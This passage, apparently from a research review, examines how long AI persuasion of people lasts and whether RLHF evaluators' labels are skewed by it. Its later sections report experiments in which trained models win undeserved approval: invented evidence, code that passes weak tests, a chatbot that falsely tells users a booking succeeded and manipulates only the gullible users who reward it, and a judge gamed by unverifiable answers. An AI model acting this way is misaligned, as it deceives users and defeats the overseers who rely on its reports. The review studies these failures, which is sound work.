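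The researchers say only that persuasion by AI kept at least as large a share of its original effect as persuasion by people. The shares remaining were 14% for AI and 5% for people, but the interval for the human effect also extends to about a quarter of its original size, so the difference doesn't establish that AI persuasion lasts longer. Even the researchers' limited conclusion went against one of their expectations, that AI persuasion would fade faster. AI models wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, which may have left people less time to think of counterarguments, and attitudes that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster.

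The follow-up on donations was more encouraging. Participants had been able to give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect, but the charity kept the money from the first round. Of all the outcomes in these studies, those first donations are the most like a label in AI training, because people made a decision under the influence of a conversation and the decision stood after the influence had gone.

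The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, that is, publicly committed to its analysis in advance, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate effects. People who had talked to AI and those who had talked to humans returned at similar rates, so selective dropout probably does not explain why AI remained more persuasive.

### Conflicting results in the first two weeks

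The amount of persuasion remaining varies more among the studies with short delays than among those with longer delays, although one might expect the short-delay studies to find the most.

Lira Luttges and colleagues found the fastest loss. Of 1,104 Democrats, 924 answered again after a week, and the gain in warmth toward Republicans had fallen from 9.75 points to 1.03, which was not statistically significant. Averages were a poor guide because so many people rated Republicans at or near zero, and a rank-based analysis estimated that 21% of the gain remained. The researchers had expected a large drop after a five-minute conversation, because people had built up their attitudes over years and the media presumably reinforced them every day.

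In the studies of morality, the effects faded much more slowly or not at all. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two models and judged after each discussion whether the action was appropriate. The models pushed the two groups' judgments apart, and two weeks later 59% of the gap remained on one measure and 74% on the other. Everyone returned for the follow-up, which is rare. However, exposure was heavy, at nearly 50 exchanges per person. The experiment also had no group without a persuasive model, so the gap measures the difference between the two models' effects, not the effect of either one alone.

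This experiment resembles labeling more closely than the political experiments do. Participants judged particular cases right after reading a model's arguments, and later judged the same cases again without them. If the effect on case judgments generally fades this slowly, most evaluators would not return to their own view after a two-week wait. But one small study of moral dilemmas is weak evidence for a general pattern, and some participants may have repeated their earlier answers because they remembered them.

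Teng and colleagues report shifts that held steady or grew, but they had only 53 participants, of whom 47 returned. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average immorality rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the comparison scenarios, which people had discussed with a neutral chatbot, also fell over the two weeks. After subtracting this drift, the shift is 0.47 points both times, so it did not grow, and people retained about 100% of it.

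Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. High and low ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate a second time, even if no one has tried to persuade them. This shift, known as regression to the mean, would not wear off, so it could be mistaken for very durable persuasion. The comparison scenarios are a weak check on it, because their ratings already averaged close to the middle. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Their participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers also shifted at first, but overall that effect had disappeared after two weeks.

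*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also found no detectable decay over 14 days, in a study of 400 people. The dialogue raised intellectual humility scores by 0.187 points, and the effect was the same size at follow-up. But the confidence interval for the change between the two measurements extends about 0.09 points in either direction, so the data are compatible with a loss of almost half the effect.

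AI persuasion also faded outside politics, in the vaccination trial. Sehgal and colleagues chose HPV partly because it is less politically polarized than COVID-19. By 45 days, neither version of their chatbot had a detectable effect on parents' intentions to vaccinate their children. Government health leaflets of about 600 words did at least as well as the chatbots on the day and still had a modest effect at 45 days. So the persuasion that is strongest or most interactive at first does not necessarily last.

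The evidence on conspiracy theories is harder to use because the follow-ups asked about different beliefs from the ones people had discussed. Both of the experiments by Costello and colleagues reduced people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points. Two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the chatbot were less likely to think the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden. Discussing the Kirk assassination had no significant effect on beliefs about a later church shooting when people were asked a month afterward. By the method from the election study, 12% of the immediate change carried over to the church shooting and 19% to other popular conspiracy theories. These percentages measure how far doubt spread from one belief to another, not how much of the original change lasted, which may have been more or less. Earlier work by Costello and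 two of the same coauthors did find a lasting reduction in belief in long-established conspiracy theories, with follow-ups at about ten days and two months.

### Why one half-life does not fit

If AI persuasion faded at a constant rate, studies with different delays should give roughly the same half-life. The two studies by Hackenburg's group are the best pair to compare, because both measured the attitudes of people in the UK to political issues. Taking 39%, the middle of the 2025 range, as the retention after 30 days gives

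half-life = 30 · ln 2 / ln(1 / 0.39) ≈ 22 days.

The 2026 study had 1.9 of 12.9 points left after about 300 days, which gives

half-life = 300 · ln 2 / ln(12.9 / 1.9) ≈ 109 days.

Neither half-life fits the other study's results. With a half-life of 22 days, the 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after 300 days. With a half-life of 109 days, 83% of the 2025 effect should have survived the first month, about twice what the researchers found. The later estimate behind the 109-day figure is imprecise, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The bottom of its confidence interval (0.4 points) gives a half-life of 60 days. Even if everyone had also come back after only five months, the half-life would be 30 days, still longer than 22.

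A curve that drops quickly and then levels off would fit both figures. If part of the effect disappears entirely within the first month and the rest fades slowly, the slow part would have to be about 43% of the immediate effect, with a half-life of around 190 days. This is only a sketch, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can always be made to pass through two points. The warmth study gives some independent support for a fast early loss, because retention of 11–21% after a week implies a half-life of two or three days. But that retention is far below 43%, which casts doubt on these particular numbers.

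The studies being compared also differed in more than their delays. The 2026 experiments used newer models, told all of them to persuade by giving information, covered 10 issues instead of 707, and had conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. If persuasion of that kind lasts longer, the effect in each study could fade at its own constant rate, with no fast early phase. Settling this would require questioning the same people about the same issue after a day, a week, a month and a year. Of the studies in the table, only the vaccination trial had more than one follow-up.

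Even a well-measured curve would be an average over many people. The same curve could result if everyone lost a little over half of their shift quickly and kept the rest for months, or if some people lost all of theirs in days while others kept nearly all of it. The difference matters to a developer choosing auditors, because in the second case some auditors would hardly recover at all.

### What the fading means for a label

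In the largest studies, most of the effect on political attitudes was gone within about a month, and little was left after ten months. Someone who judged a model's political arguments after that long would be much closer to their original view. These follow-ups also meet the condition for a useful delayed judgment, because people gave their later ratings without rereading the conversation.

Persuasion has its largest effect right after the conversation, when a label would normally be given. In the 2026 study, the effect was nearly seven times as large then as at follow-up, and a label given immediately would reflect all of it. People were also poor at noticing when they should resist, as Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims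 were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Some of the early loss may come from people moving their rating to be agreeable, or because they think the researchers want them to, and then answering normally a month later, rather than from persuasion wearing off. Costello and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this is not a meaningful problem in anonymous online studies. If it does happen, it weakens the claim that AI changes minds, but it does little to protect the feedback, because a label given out of politeness trains the reward model just as a sincere one does.

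The period that matters most for correcting labels has the least evidence. A developer could plausibly ask evaluators to reconsider their judgments the next morning or the following week, but hardly after ten months. In the earlier worked example, people preferred the better answer again once the persuasion fell below 60% of its initial strength. That would take about two days at the rate found in the warmth study, and 16 days with a half-life of 22 days. If much of the effect fades overnight, waiting until the next morning might be enough. None of these studies followed up with people within the first few days, so we don't know which estimate is closer.

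### How far the results carry over to evaluators

All of this evidence comes from volunteers, and most of the studies recruited them through paid online panels. In the published review file for the election study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objected that people who choose to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Like the earlier objection about payment, this matters less for labeling, since evaluators also choose to do the work.

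Dropout is a harder problem because the people who return may differ from those who don't. In the vaccination trial, 31% of parents had no rating at 45 days. Some left much earlier, including 72 parents assigned to a chatbot who opened the survey but never gave a rating afterward, compared with 20 in the other two groups. If those parents left because the chatbot annoyed them, the ratings of those who stayed would make the immediate effect look larger than it was. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, which helps only if the people who left resemble those who stayed in the ways that affect their ratings.

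The choice of topics may make persuasion appear to fade faster than it would for an evaluator. After talking to a chatbot about Harris or Trump, participants kept encountering news and arguments about both candidates, so some of the apparent decay may be other people persuading them back. An evaluator who accepts a wrong answer about an obscure point of astronomy will probably not hear it contradicted in the following month. But people care less about such points and may forget the answer altogether.

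These studies measured attitudes, beliefs, intentions or moral judgments, but participants never chose the better of two AI answers, waited, and chose again. In most of the studies, researchers instructed the model to change people's minds about a topic, though in the warmth study they only told it to answer as a typical Republican. A model in ordinary training only has to win approval for an answer, which may take much less persuasion and may have a different lasting effect.

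## Studies of repeated exposure

Most of the follow-ups in the previous section measured how much attitude change remained after the persuasion stopped. But an evaluator keeps reading new outputs throughout a labeling contract, and the renewal claim is that this repeated exposure offsets the decay. Much of the evidence comes from television advertising, because campaigns repeat their messages daily for weeks and then stop on a known date.

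### Daily advertising in the 2000 election

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, matched records of political advertising in the 75 largest American media markets to telephone interviews with about 12,000 people. The interviews took place during the last two months of the presidential race between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Interviewers called a new sample each day, so the researchers could estimate how much people's preferences depended on that day's ads and on those of each earlier day, going back six weeks. They measured how much more one candidate advertised than the other, since equal amounts of advertising tend to cancel out.

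Per viewing, ads from the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as ads from the previous six weeks. Ads had no detectable effect on the 7% of people who reported watching no television news, which suggests that the ads, rather than other campaigning in the same places, moved opinion.

Hill and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing two ways of forming an opinion. In *memory-based processing*, people asked for an opinion form one from whatever comes to mind, so an ad affects their answer only while they remember it. In *online processing* (unrelated to the internet), people update a running evaluation as each message arrives and store the result, which can outlast any memory of the message. If most viewers use memory-based processing and a few use online processing, advertising should have a large effect that fades quickly and a small one that lasts.

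People are more likely to process a message online, updating their opinion as they take it in, when they expect to evaluate something afterward. Evaluators always expect this, so persuasion may wear off more slowly for them than for someone half-watching television. That would weaken the reassuring argument, although people who think harder about a message may also be harder to persuade.

The researchers' main estimate is a half-life of about four days, but it depends heavily on the curve they fit. An exponential curve, which loses the same proportion each day, gives 11 days. A power curve, which drops quickly and then levels off, gives two days. The curves that level off fit slightly better, and on one of them 80% of the effect is gone after three days, whereas a four-day half-life would leave more than half of it. Four days is therefore best treated as a rough middle value. A re-test with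 data from the 2012 election gave about three days, but that estimate is also imprecise.

The shape of the decay curve can matter more than its half-life for the renewal claim. The curve r(t) = (t + 1)^(−0.62), with t in days, has the same 2-day half-life as the power estimate and leaves about 10% of the effect after six weeks. The table compares this curve with exponential curves for a 10-point effect that someone receives once a week for six weeks, using the simple addition from the theory section.

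| Decay curve | Half-life | Left a week after one exposure | Left a week after the sixth exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 days | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| Exponential | 4 days | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Exponential | 11 days | 6.4 points | 16.8 points |
| Power | 2 days | 2.8 points | 9.4 points |

The power curve has the same half-life as the first exponential curve, but it leaves an effect nine times as large after six exposures, because the small remnants of the early exposures hardly shrink, and they add up. Someone who knew only that half of an effect disappears in two days might wrongly conclude that a week between batches is enough for evaluators to recover.

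### Whether a steady flow holds the effect in place

Hill and colleagues conclude that short-lived effects become long-term ones if the messages that cause them keep coming. They illustrate this by simulating a candidate who runs two ads a day for six weeks against an opponent who runs one. In a presidential race, one day of this advantage gains the candidate about 0.5 percentage points of the vote that day. Six weeks of it gain 2.9 points on the day after the last ad, and about half of that comes from the final week.

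In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was only one or two days. One day of the advantage was worth about 2.5 points immediately, and six weeks of it were worth 2.6 points the day after. The effect of the presidential ads built up to several times that of a single day, while six weeks of the 2006 ads had about the same effect as one day. But the 2006 effect also persisted as long as the ads continued.

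These totals are uncertain, with standard errors of more than a point. They also come from a model that adds up the remaining effects of each day's ads, which assumes that today's ads work equally well whatever ran last week. The data show fairly clearly that recent ads matter most, but the conclusion about continuous messages is inferred from the decay curves. The study did not compare people whose exposure continued with people whose exposure was deliberately cut off.

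*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) came closer to doing that. During Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election race, his campaign let the researchers randomize when its television ads started in 18 media markets and how many ran each week. Pollsters interviewed voters every day. Perry's standing rose by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when ads aired, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. The effect in the following week was −0.17 points, which is practically zero.

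If last week's ads add nothing to this week's opinions, then this week's ads must account for the whole lift in a market with three weeks of ads. Each week's ads would renew the effect, but it wouldn't build up over time. However, the 4.73 points are an average over weeks, so they don't show whether the ads worked as well in the third week as in the first.

Repeated exposure can also make a short-lived effect look durable. Hill and colleagues mention an earlier study in which presidential debates shifted preferences for at least ten days, possibly because the media kept reporting who had won. A researcher who didn't know about the coverage would have credited the debates themselves with a lasting effect.

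### From passing opinions to recorded votes

Short-lived persuasion from ads affected votes in the 2000 election, as well as what people said in telephone interviews. Hill and colleagues analyzed county-level returns because an interview has no consequences, so people might only repeat the last thing they heard and then vote for more considered reasons. Per viewing, ads from the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect on the vote as ads from the previous 42 days.

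A ballot, like a label, stays the same when the opinion behind it changes. In 2006 the heaviest advertiser in the sample was Deborah Pryce, a Republican congresswoman in Ohio. The researchers' model implies that her advertising advantage in the last week was worth about 2.2 points, and she won by less than one point. If the estimate is right, she may have owed her seat to an effect that was mostly gone within a week.

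In California's 2010 race for governor, Meg Whitman spent $140 million, mostly on summer advertising, while her opponent spent $25 million. She led until mid-September, fell behind when her opponent began to spend, and lost. Hill and colleagues say that votes in such races can be "rented" but not bought. In labeling, a change in attitude that lasts a few minutes is enough to affect the label.

### Maintenance and accumulation

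An experiment could show a persuasive message to one group in week one, a second group in week two, a third group in both weeks and a fourth group in neither, then ask everyone for their opinion just after the week-two showing. If opinions have moved further in the group that saw the message twice than in the group that saw it only in week two, the effect has accumulated. If they have moved further than in the group that saw it only in week one, the repeat has made up for some of the decay, which is called *maintenance*.

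For the renewal claim to hold, repeated exposure only has to maintain the effect. An auditor never fully recovers if each new batch of outputs brings the effect back to its first peak.

Political scientists have mostly tested whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate. Levendusky (2013) found that several editorials from partisan news outlets polarized like-minded readers more than one did, but the second exposure added less than the first. Lecheler and de Vreese (2013) found that repeated exposure may have no effect beyond that of a single exposure. This result is compatible with the renewal claim, because we would expect it if each repeat restored the effect to its original size. But the repeat might also have done nothing because the first effect had not yet faded. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with people who saw the message only once, on the earlier date.

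In November 2017 political scientists tried to measure whether persuasion accumulates with repeated exposure, in a survey that began with 7,385 people. Participants read an article against legalizing marijuana in the style of Fox News, one in favor in the style of MSNBC, or one about grocery shopping. A week later they read another. The researchers had assigned both articles for 1,192 participants, but divided them among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 people in each. The interval for the effect of two Fox-style articles ran from −5.0 to 5.7 times the effect of one, which is compatible with strong accumulation, no accumulation or a complete backlash.

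The researchers then calculated that a reliable test would need 36,439 people with all nine combinations, or 12,146 with only three groups, even if the second article added as much as the first. They decided that most research budgets couldn't cover this and ran two more experiments in 2021 that tested only persistence. An MSNBC video about breaking up big technology companies raised the number of companies people wanted to break up by 0.49, and 0.23 of that remained a week later. The effect of a Fox article on the same question fell from 0.21 to about zero.

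Repeated exposure would be easier to test with AI conversations, because they can have larger effects and the sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In the main analysis of the 2017 survey, the Fox article initially moved opinion by about 0.13 standard deviations, while the vaccination chatbot in the previous section produced a shift of 0.33 to 0.48. An effect three times as large as the article's would reduce the required sample from 12,146 people to about 1,350. That would be enough to detect maintenance if the repeat added a full new effect. If the repeat only restored the original effect after 70% had decayed, the test would need about 2,700 people.

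Detecting accumulation would take around 15,000 people under the same assumptions, because the difference would be only the 30% of the effect left over from the first conversation. The comparison that matters most for the renewal claim needs fewer people, but none of the experiments described here ran it with AI outputs.

Repetition may work differently when messages disagree. Chong and Druckman (2010) found that when people encountered opposing arguments days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had decayed. In an experiment by Mitchell (2012), which Hill and colleagues describe, people read about a new position held by a fictitious candidate each week. The latest position dominated their evaluation of the candidate that week, even though they had kept a running tally of the earlier ones.

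This supports optimism about renewal, because a single opposing message can displace the effect that earlier messages built up. It is less reassuring about labels, because the latest message an evaluator has read is normally the output on the screen.

### Repeated conversations with AI

Several recent studies had people talk to AI models repeatedly over days or weeks. The largest, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three chatbots or to a group with no chatbot. One chatbot affirmed whatever the person thought, one stayed neutral and one challenged the person's reasoning. People discussed personal dilemmas with their chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks.

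People felt increasingly understood by both the affirming and the neutral chatbot, and the increase was steeper with the affirming one. The researchers reset the chat history after every session, so the chatbots couldn't have been learning more about the person. No other post-session rating rose. Certainty about one's own view stayed flat or fell slightly, and the affirming chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility compared with the neutral one. Repeated affirmation might still lead to overconfidence over a period longer than the study's three weeks.

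Ibrahim and colleagues also asked each week whether people would rather take a personal problem to the chatbot or to friends and family. The affirming chatbot narrowed the gap between the two by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale, compared with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted through all three weeks, as we would expect if repeated sessions maintained it. But nobody stopped talking to the affirming chatbot partway through, so we can't tell whether the difference would have lasted without the later sessions.

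In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. About 55% chose the affirming one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. RLHF records a similar kind of choice. If feeling understood drives the choice and also grows with exposure, experienced evaluators might favor affirming answers more than new ones do. This is speculation, since the participants were new to the chatbots.

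In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. Some of the chatbots had personal information about the user, from a survey or earlier conversations, and others had none. With each session, people in all the groups felt closer to the chatbot, thought it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. Ratings of competence rose by 0.14 points per session, or over half a point by the fifth day, but ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's responses were did not change.

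Judgments of competence are about the chatbot, while judgments of appropriateness are about what it wrote and so are closer to labels. This suggests that repeated exposure could affect auditors more than people who compare answers, because general trust in the model cancels out when someone compares two of its answers. However, the study had no group without a chatbot, and greater trust may have been justified if the advice was good.

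The same objection applies to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a study in which people discussed misinformation with an AI model over four weeks. Their agreement with the model rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while the measure of independent thinking did not detectably change. They questioned the model more at week two than at the start, but this increase had partly reversed by week four. Agreeing more often with a model that is usually right is sensible, but it becomes a problem when the model is wrong and the person is no longer in the habit of checking.

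*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to repeated persuasion on one subject. In the study, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations, keeping the same model and the same topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) throughout. The paper presents the data for others to analyze and draws no conclusion about whether the effects grew.

Everyone in *Talk2AI* had all four conversations, so the data can't show whether a change in attitude would have faded in someone who stopped after the first. The timing of the questions would otherwise suit a test of whether repeated conversations maintain such a change. People rated their trust in language models before each conversation, a week after the previous one, when any effect on trust would be at its lowest. They reported their change of opinion after each conversation, when it would be near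 its peak.

### Whether evaluators would respond the same way

None of these studies involved evaluators, and labeling work differs from them in ways that mostly weaken the renewal claim.

A political campaign repeats the same message for weeks, but an evaluator may go from a question about Venus to one about taxes to a broken program within an hour. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a 7-point scale on the issue they discussed, and that the effect lasted at least a month. The effects on other issues were very small and not statistically significant. Reading a persuasive answer about taxes will therefore probably not renew an evaluator's mistaken belief about Venus. Trust in the model, or a taste for its style, could still carry over from one topic to the next. Akbulut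 and colleagues found that trust grew even though they assigned a new topic each day, but all the topics concerned relationships.

The outputs may also push raters' attitudes in different directions. In the 2000 election, the candidates concentrated their ads in the same competitive states, so most of the ads' effects canceled out. Something similar should happen when a model writes one answer for a claim and another against it. This canceling probably weakens as training proceeds, because RLHF makes the style that raters prefer more common. Outputs that disagree about facts could still all encourage raters to trust the same style, for example confident and well-organized prose.

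The AI studies offer little sign that experience makes evaluators more suspicious by teaching them what the model's mistakes look like. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people were at first less willing to take advice from a chatbot that had survey information about them than from one that didn't, possibly because they found this intrusive. About half of that gap had closed by the fifth session. But the participants were asking for advice about their relationships and had no correct answers to check it against. An evaluator who regularly learns which approved answers were wrong has a much better chance of learning what to be suspicious of.

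Finally, companies may rotate their staff. Someone who labels for a week and then leaves gets no further exposure, so nothing maintains the effect. But the replacement has no practice resisting the model's style. Research on partisan news suggests that effects may be larger on people with little previous exposure. If that holds for evaluators, frequent rotation would keep bringing in the people most easily swayed by the style, and would help the judgment of those who leave more than it would improve the labels.

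## Experiments in which training changes what evaluators approve

Developers using RLHF don't set out to write persuasive messages, so persuasion that lasts only a few minutes is a serious problem only if training itself tends to produce outputs that strongly sway evaluators while they are labeling. Several teams have tested this by training a model and checking whether evaluators' approval rose faster than the quality of its outputs.

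### People judging against the clock

In an early test, Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students from the freelancing site Upwork, received the passage and the argument and had three minutes to choose an answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

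The question-answering model went through RLHF twice, with different reward models. One was trained on earlier human ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This was meant to imitate the students, who had written two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

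| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes on the post-RLHF outputs, so a few gullible people don't explain the result either.

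These figures give a rough size for the labeling-time effect. Wen and colleagues calculated the approval of wrong outputs only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so correctness cannot explain the rise. In log-odds, the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is

ln(0.651 / 0.349) − ln(0.410 / 0.590) ≈ 0.99.

The Chatbot Arena version gives the same figure, and the programs give about 0.78. In the theory section's worked example, a δ of 0.5 was enough for the worse answer to win most comparisons. The match is loose because these evaluators judged single outputs, not pairs, but the effect is clearly large enough to matter.

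After RLHF, the arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and the wrong programs tended to pass them. One program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, and the evaluator was certain it was correct. The programming result is closer to the hidden errors in the theory of Lang and colleagues than to persuasion by argument. It also gives little reason to expect the evaluator's mistaken belief to fade, since someone who thinks a program works will probably keep thinking so until it fails.

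As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than in the main experiment. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from the rest of the training procedure.

### What the reward model did not receive

Critics later inspected the code and found that, in the question-answering task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, the models had no way to check which answer was correct, so they could score arguments only on how correct they sounded. In the notation of the theory section, the reward depended almost entirely on δ rather than on the quality gap Δq.

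The model in training also had limited information, because the code cut its passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, almost nine in ten no longer contained enough to settle the question. When a model can't find the right answer, it can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively for a guess.

The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both models, a newer base model, and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the missing text and partly on the older model or its prompts.

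Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the passage on purpose, to imitate a judge who has no time to check a long text. This fairly describes some labeling work. But their paper had not mentioned the choice, and the choice weakens their claim to have studied a standard training process.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so its main result stands: the trained model's wrong answers fooled more people, even though those people had the passage in front of them. But it no longer follows that ordinary RLHF would produce such a model. The programming result is more reliable, because passing two tests does give some information about correctness. About 30% of the programming problem descriptions were also cut off, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

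The original experiment and the repeat suggest that optimization finds outputs with a large labeling-time effect when the reward contains little information about the truth, and mostly finds better answers when it contains a lot. Rewards from real evaluators contain an intermediate amount, which depends on the task and how much time the evaluators have.

The experiment shows that training can produce outputs that win undeserved approval, but it leaves two parts of the argument untested. Nobody asked the evaluators again a day or a week later, so we don't know whether their mistaken beliefs faded. And no model was trained on their mistaken judgments, because the rewards came from older ratings, website visitors or simple tests.

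Training can also increase misleading language that contains no outright error. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words became about 10% more frequent and empty rhetoric about 6%. This doesn't prove that evasive wording raised the ratings, since the answers may also have improved in other ways.

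### Simulated users who approve too soon

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. In each round, a language model played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones with the updated chatbot. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a restaurant table and received an error message that the user could not see. Over the rounds, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded.

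A user in that position approves immediately and learns the truth only at the restaurant, after the approval has entered the training data. Williams and colleagues cite this shortsightedness as one reason user feedback goes wrong. One proposed solution is to train on hindsight feedback.

The chatbot also learned to recognize and manipulate the users who would reward it for doing so, even when they were only 2% of all users, and it behaved properly with the rest. This would make the problem hard to find in an ordinary audit. Mixing in safety training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behavior only a little. Using AI models to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

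The researchers designed these simulated users to be gullible, so the study shows what training does with such users but not how common they are. It was still an early warning about a kind of feedback that later contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Correct labels that teach the wrong lesson

A dataset can teach a model unwanted behavior even if nobody makes a mistake. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) study what happens when a model's better answers also contain something unwanted. Evaluators choose those answers for their quality, but the labels don't record the reason. Because the model being trained generates the answers, its tendencies determine which features appear together in the data.

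The researchers deliberately built such a model, using a harmless habit as the unwanted feature. The model tended to mention "AI" in its good answers but not in its poor ones, whether or not it was relevant. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. Twenty people judged answers to 1,000 of the prompts, with similar results (36% and 1.3%).

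Given two answers with otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher 77% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%.

Hahm and colleagues then gave models nine more serious biases, including sexist claims, praise for particular brands and a tendency toward self-preservation. This time they picked the answer with the highest reward out of as many as 16, without further training. All nine biases became more common. Even when the answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 tripled their share, from 11% to 33%. When they were no better, the share did not rise.

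This problem differs from persuasion and is in one respect worse, because waiting doesn't correct it. The evaluators in the experiment judged the answers correctly, so they had no temporary effect to recover from, and someone who looked at the same pair a month later would presumably give the same label. But an auditor who read a few dozen answers from the final model would almost certainly notice that all of them mentioned AI, whereas a mild political slant would be harder to spot.

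The researchers tried several remedies:

- **More training rounds.** They collected new labels on the trained model's answers, added them to the old ones and trained the original model again. The second and third rounds made little difference. By the fifth, the bias grew much more slowly, but so did the quality of the answers.
- **Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features.** Two of these kept the bias rate to 59% and 67%. Their answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for a third design that let the bias reach 100%.
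- **Reward models from elsewhere.** Four outside reward models had no preference for the word, but choosing the highest-scoring answer still increased the bias, because the biased answers really were better.

The slow improvement over the rounds happened because new data diluted the older, skewed data, not because anyone noticed the error and corrected it. Almost every new answer mentioned AI, so the new pairs rarely compared an answer that used the word with one that didn't. The improvement is therefore less reason for optimism than it seems.

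Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether ordinary training ever links quality to an unwanted habit in this way. In one of their tests, having the link in 5% of the preference data was enough, so the link would not have to be common.

### Judges with no memory

An AI judge is a language model that reads one output or a pair of outputs and returns a verdict that can serve as a label or reward. If it starts each item with an empty context, its retention is zero, like that of the "stateless" evaluator in Lang and colleagues' theory.

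Training can still exploit such a judge, at least on problems that the model in training usually gets wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model write answers to grade-school math problems and then judge them without an answer key. Training favored the answers the model accepted over those it rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that left no room for working. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

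The gap between approval and accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

approval − accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · m,

which can't exceed 1 − a. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and the measured gap was 74. When the model could write out its reasoning, it got 84% of a related set of problems right before training, and the gap afterwards was 9 points out of a possible 16. The formula is plain arithmetic, so it applies to human evaluators too. Undeserved approval can't grow large on tasks that a model nearly always gets right, but it can on the hardest ones, where people also have the most trouble checking.

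Waiting before judging an answer also helps less when the judge has no memory. A week later, a person can judge the answer from what they remember or have since found out, but a judge without memory can only read it again, and the same wording will usually have the same effect.

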